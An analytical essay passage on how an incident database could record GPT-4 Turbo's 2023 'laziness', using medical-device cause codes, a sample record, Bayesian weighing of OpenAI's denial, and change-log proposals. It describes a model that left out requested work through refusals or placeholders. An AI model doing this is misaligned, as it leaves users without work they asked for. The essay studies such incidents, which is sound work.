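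In one example, AI software for chest X-rays failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with a chronic lung disease, who later needed intensive care. The manufacturer found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and the cause code is "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process". The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. GPT-4 Turbo may likewise have been better in general but lazier on some requests. The cause code doesn't distinguish the unbalanced data from the update, and the shortage of elderly patients alone doesn't explain why earlier versions didn't have the problem.

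If GPT-4 Turbo had been a medical device, OpenAI's statement of 8 December would have resembled an initial report with the code "Conclusion Not Yet Available". OpenAI would later have had to replace that code with a cause or with "Cause Not Established", and list what it had done to investigate. It never published anything equivalent. Outsiders' position is closer to the dialysis case. They have users' accounts and some test results, but not ChatGPT's November configuration, and they can no longer test the API snapshot.

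The comparison is limited because device manufacturers also investigate their own products and choose their own codes, so "Cause Not Established" can be a convenient answer for them. Unlike OpenAI, they report to a regulator, which may ask for more detail about the cause. That system is expensive, which is easier to justify for a defibrillator than for a chatbot that leaves tasks unfinished.

### Four situations behind a missing cause

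When OpenAI released the January snapshot, the cause of the old one's laziness may have been unknown because nobody had looked for it. OpenAI had promised to look into "fixing" the problem, and a developer can fix a problem without finding its cause.

Or OpenAI may have investigated and found no cause. Its engineers could have compared old and new system prompts, tested different servers and examined the post-training data without finding a likely explanation. The cause would be unknown in this case too, but the results would help anyone who investigated again. For example, if 500 requests with the October prompt had produced as many lazy answers as 500 with the November prompt, the prompt would be unlikely to have had a large effect.

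A third possibility is that OpenAI found the cause and didn't disclose it. Companies do this even for small incidents. OpenAI's *Degraded performance in the API for GPT-4o mini* (2024) covers a 39-minute API fault on 4 September 2024. Nine minutes after announcing that it was investigating, OpenAI reported that it had "identified the root cause and implemented a fix", but the notice does not name the cause. A database that listed the cause as simply unknown would mislead readers, because OpenAI claimed to know it.

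According to Matsakis, two OpenAI employees mentioned an unnamed bug in 2023. It may be another such case, though it may have had little to do with unfinished answers.

Finally, several causes may have acted together in a way that makes their shares impossible to separate. Suppose that OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt, with these effects:

| Weights | System prompt | Lazy answers |
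|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5% |
| Old | New | 6% |
| New | Old | 8% |
| New | New | 20% |

The two changes together add 15 percentage points. If OpenAI changed the weights first, the weights would appear to add 3 points and the prompt 12. If it changed the prompt first, the prompt would appear to add 1 point and the weights 14. Depending on the order, the weights are responsible for either 20% or 93% of the increase. Averaging the two orders would assign 8.5 points to the weights, but this would be a convention for dividing the increase. OpenAI could therefore know everything about what happened and still have no single cause to record.

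OpenAI's December posts fit all four situations. A company could write "Model behavior can be unpredictable" before investigating, after a failed investigation, or while keeping a finding to itself. The sentence would also describe two interacting changes fairly, if vaguely. CFO Dive came closest to reporting that OpenAI had admitted it didn't know the cause. It wrote that OpenAI had said the changes were not "easily explained", but this was the publication's paraphrase, and it could also fit a complicated explanation that OpenAI had already worked out.

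OpenAI may also have not yet started looking on 8 December and then might have known the cause by 25 January, when it announced the new snapshot. Each possibility calls for a different next step. If nobody investigated, someone with access could start. If OpenAI had an unpublished finding, asking for it would be quicker than running new tests. If several causes interacted, testing them one at a time could miss most of the effect.

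### A sample record for the laziness of 2023

The record below combines GMF's confidence labels with the medical practice of separating observations from conclusions. It adds the label "weak" for a candidate that has some support but not enough to be a potential cause.

| Field | Entry and evidence | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | From late November 2023, users reported answers that left out requested work through refusals, templates or placeholder comments | Known | User posts; Aider's tests |
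| Size of the change | No published measurement for ordinary use | Unknown | None |
| Developer's claim | Model not updated since 11 November; laziness unintentional; fix under consideration | Known that OpenAI wrote it; contents unverified | OpenAI's posts, December 2023 |
| Excluded cause | Training after 11 November, including learning from users' conversations | Conditional on the claim being true and "model" meaning the weights | OpenAI's posts |
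| Candidate: earlier post-training | API users also complained, and OpenAI responded with a new snapshot | Potential | Forum posts; Aider; OpenAI, January 2024 |
| Candidate: ChatGPT's instructions or tools | Tools merged on 6 November; cannot explain the API complaints | Potential, for part of the problem | OpenAI's announcement; Mollick |
| Candidate: serving system | Later faults show that it can happen; nothing specific links it to 2023 | Weak | Anthropic, 2025 |
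| Candidate: December date in the prompt | One positive test and one failed repeat; complaints began in November | Weak | Lynch; Arawjo |
| Candidate: deliberate cost-saving | OpenAI had a motive but denied intent; API customers paid for each token | Weak | Matsakis; OpenAI's posts |
| Candidate: harder requests or more noticing | New tools invited bigger tasks, and the complaints received publicity | Potential, for part of the complaints | User posts; press reports |
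| Conclusion | Cause not established; public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI completed an investigation | Known | OpenAI's posts and later announcements |
| Last review | Reopen if OpenAI publishes a cause, test results or a record of changes | Not applicable | 7 October 2026 |

The row for the developer's claim needs separate judgements of whether OpenAI said it had not updated the model and whether that was true. The public posts make the first certain, but they don't establish the second. If the database had a single confidence box, an annotator might mark the claim "known" because OpenAI made it, and a later reader would take that as support for the claim being true.

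The exclusion is conditional for the same reason. If OpenAI's records later showed that it had retrained the model on 20 November, the reviewer would have to restore training after 11 November as a possible cause. The reviewer can see from the condition that this entry depends on the claim, which would not be clear if the entry just said "excluded".

The labels involve judgement. Someone who gives more weight to OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity might rate deliberate cost-saving as "potential", and someone who distrusts Lynch's test might remove the date. The evidence beside each label lets the next reviewer disagree with the rating without starting again.

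### What OpenAI's statement adds

The statement adds a date to the record. OpenAI acknowledged the problem 32 days after announcing GPT-4 Turbo, without publishing a cause. Without the posts, a reader in 2026 might suppose that OpenAI had explained the laziness at the time and that the explanation had since disappeared from the web. If OpenAI published a cause tomorrow, the posts would also let readers ask when it had found out.

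OpenAI's posts also make it harder to record a popular guess as the cause. By mid-December, the winter-break hypothesis had a memorable story, a test with a tiny p-value and plenty of press coverage. An annotator who relied on the number of articles might well have recorded it as the known cause. OpenAI's statement doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it shows that the company had not confirmed it. The winter-break entry should therefore have a lower rating than the entry for the goblin habit of 2026, for which OpenAI published a cause.

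An open entry also gives a later reviewer a reason to revisit it. IMDRF expects a manufacturer to send an updated report when new information changes the codes, but the original problem code should still describe what people observed at the time. For GPT-4 Turbo, a reviewer could have added Aider's results in December 2023, lowered the rating for the winter-break hypothesis after the two 2026 studies of dates in prompts, and left the description of the one-row CSV file unchanged.

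A label such as "cause not established" can become permanent because nobody is responsible for reviewing it. OpenAI gave no date for reporting back, and no outside body was waiting for an answer. When OpenAI released the January snapshot, attention moved to whether it worked.

OpenAI had reason not to confirm that its new flagship model had become lazy, and in July one of its executives had suggested that users were noticing old faults. The acknowledgement in December is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed there was a real problem, but this doesn't make its account of the reasons equally reliable.

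### Why the denial is weak evidence

OpenAI had little to lose by calling the behaviour unintentional. Nobody outside the company could check the claim, and the alternative was to admit making a paid product worse on purpose. OpenAI also said that models can be unpredictable, which conveniently attributed the trouble to a general property of the technology, though the company had chosen how to train, configure and release this model.

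Bayes' theorem shows how little such a denial should change anyone's mind. The theorem combines an initial probability with how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that OpenAI deliberately made answers shorter to save money. If it did, there is an 80% chance that it would deny having made the model lazy on purpose. If it didn't, there is a 90% chance of a denial, since even an innocent company sometimes stays silent. After the denial, the probability of deliberate cost-saving is

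(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%.

The denial has lowered the probability from 30% to 28%, because a guilty company would have denied it almost as readily as an innocent one. Silence would have been more informative. With the same numbers, the probability after no denial would be

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.13 ≈ 46%.

Every number here is debatable. A reader who thinks OpenAI would rarely lie might put the chance of a denial at 20% if the suspicion were true, and the probability that it is true would then fall to about 9%. The denial would be strong evidence for that reader, but only because they already trusted OpenAI. A reader who started out suspicious would have no reason to change their mind.

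The claim about 11 November deserves more weight, even though it appears in the same post. It gives a date, and many OpenAI employees must have known whether it was right. If OpenAI had retrained the model on 20 November, one of them could have told a journalist. Suppose that the chance of such retraining was 20%. If it had happened, OpenAI would have claimed otherwise 10% of the time, and if it hadn't, OpenAI would have mentioned this 60% of the time. The probability of retraining then falls from 20% to

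(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%.

These numbers are also invented. OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake, since an employee writing for the ChatGPT account may not have known about every small training run, or may have used "the model" loosely. Still, a specific claim that insiders could expose as false is better evidence than a general denial of bad intentions. An incident record should list the two claims separately, although OpenAI put them in one sentence.

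A stronger objection to relying on the posts at all is that developers have less reason to investigate if databases accept "behaviour can be unpredictable" as an explanation. An investigation takes engineers' time and may reveal an embarrassing decision, while a short post takes little effort and brings the company some credit for candour. The sample record leaves open whether OpenAI investigated, which is meant to avoid rewarding a post made in place of an investigation. OpenAI could not have left that question open in a medical-device report, because the form has a separate field for what the investigators did.

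### Change logs and outside investigators

OpenAI could have supported its claim with a log of every change made in November to the weights, system prompt, tools, output limits and serving system, with the time of each change and the share of users affected. If the log had shown a new system prompt on 20 November and no other change between the 11th and the 24th, investigators would have known to test the prompt first. If it had shown that the rollout of GPT-4 Turbo reached most subscribers on 20 November, the delay before the complaints would be much less puzzling.

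Dates alone would not prove a cause, and a developer may leave out changes that look routine, such as Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025. If a public log had included that change, users could at least have suggested a link to their complaints.

The developer could also falsify a log or edit it later. Publishing hashes would make this harder. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If OpenAI had published hashes of ChatGPT's weights and system prompt every day in November 2023, outsiders could have seen whether either had changed without reading them. Investigators could later have checked that the files OpenAI gave them were the originals. Hashes would not reveal a routing error, because they don't show which file a server used. OpenAI would also need to publish hashes for every version in an A/B test.

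Outside investigators with access to the old files could run the experiments that OpenAI never reported. Suppose they had an October and a November version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the serving system. They could send about 54 requests through each of the 16 possible combinations, or roughly 870 altogether. For each component, half of the answers would come from the October version and half from the November one. That would give the investigators the same 80% chance as before of detecting an average rise in lazy answers from 5% to 10%. They could not measure every interaction between components, but they would probably notice a combination as bad as the 20% in the earlier example.

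Experiments on the model can't show whether OpenAI deliberately shortened answers to save money, because that depends on what people decided. Investigators would need internal messages, the instructions given to the people who rated answers, and interviews with staff. They might have a 20% chance of finding nothing incriminating if OpenAI had shortened answers on purpose, and a 90% chance if it had not. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of deliberate cost-saving from 30% to about 9%, whereas OpenAI's own denial lowered it to 28%.

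Investigators with such access would have to work under confidentiality rules, because the weights are valuable and the logs contain private conversations, and they could publish only part of what they saw. An investigator whom OpenAI had chosen and paid might also hesitate to embarrass it. The investigation could still end with the cause not established, as the defibrillator investigation did, but the investigators could then list the tests they had run and the causes that the results had made unlikely.
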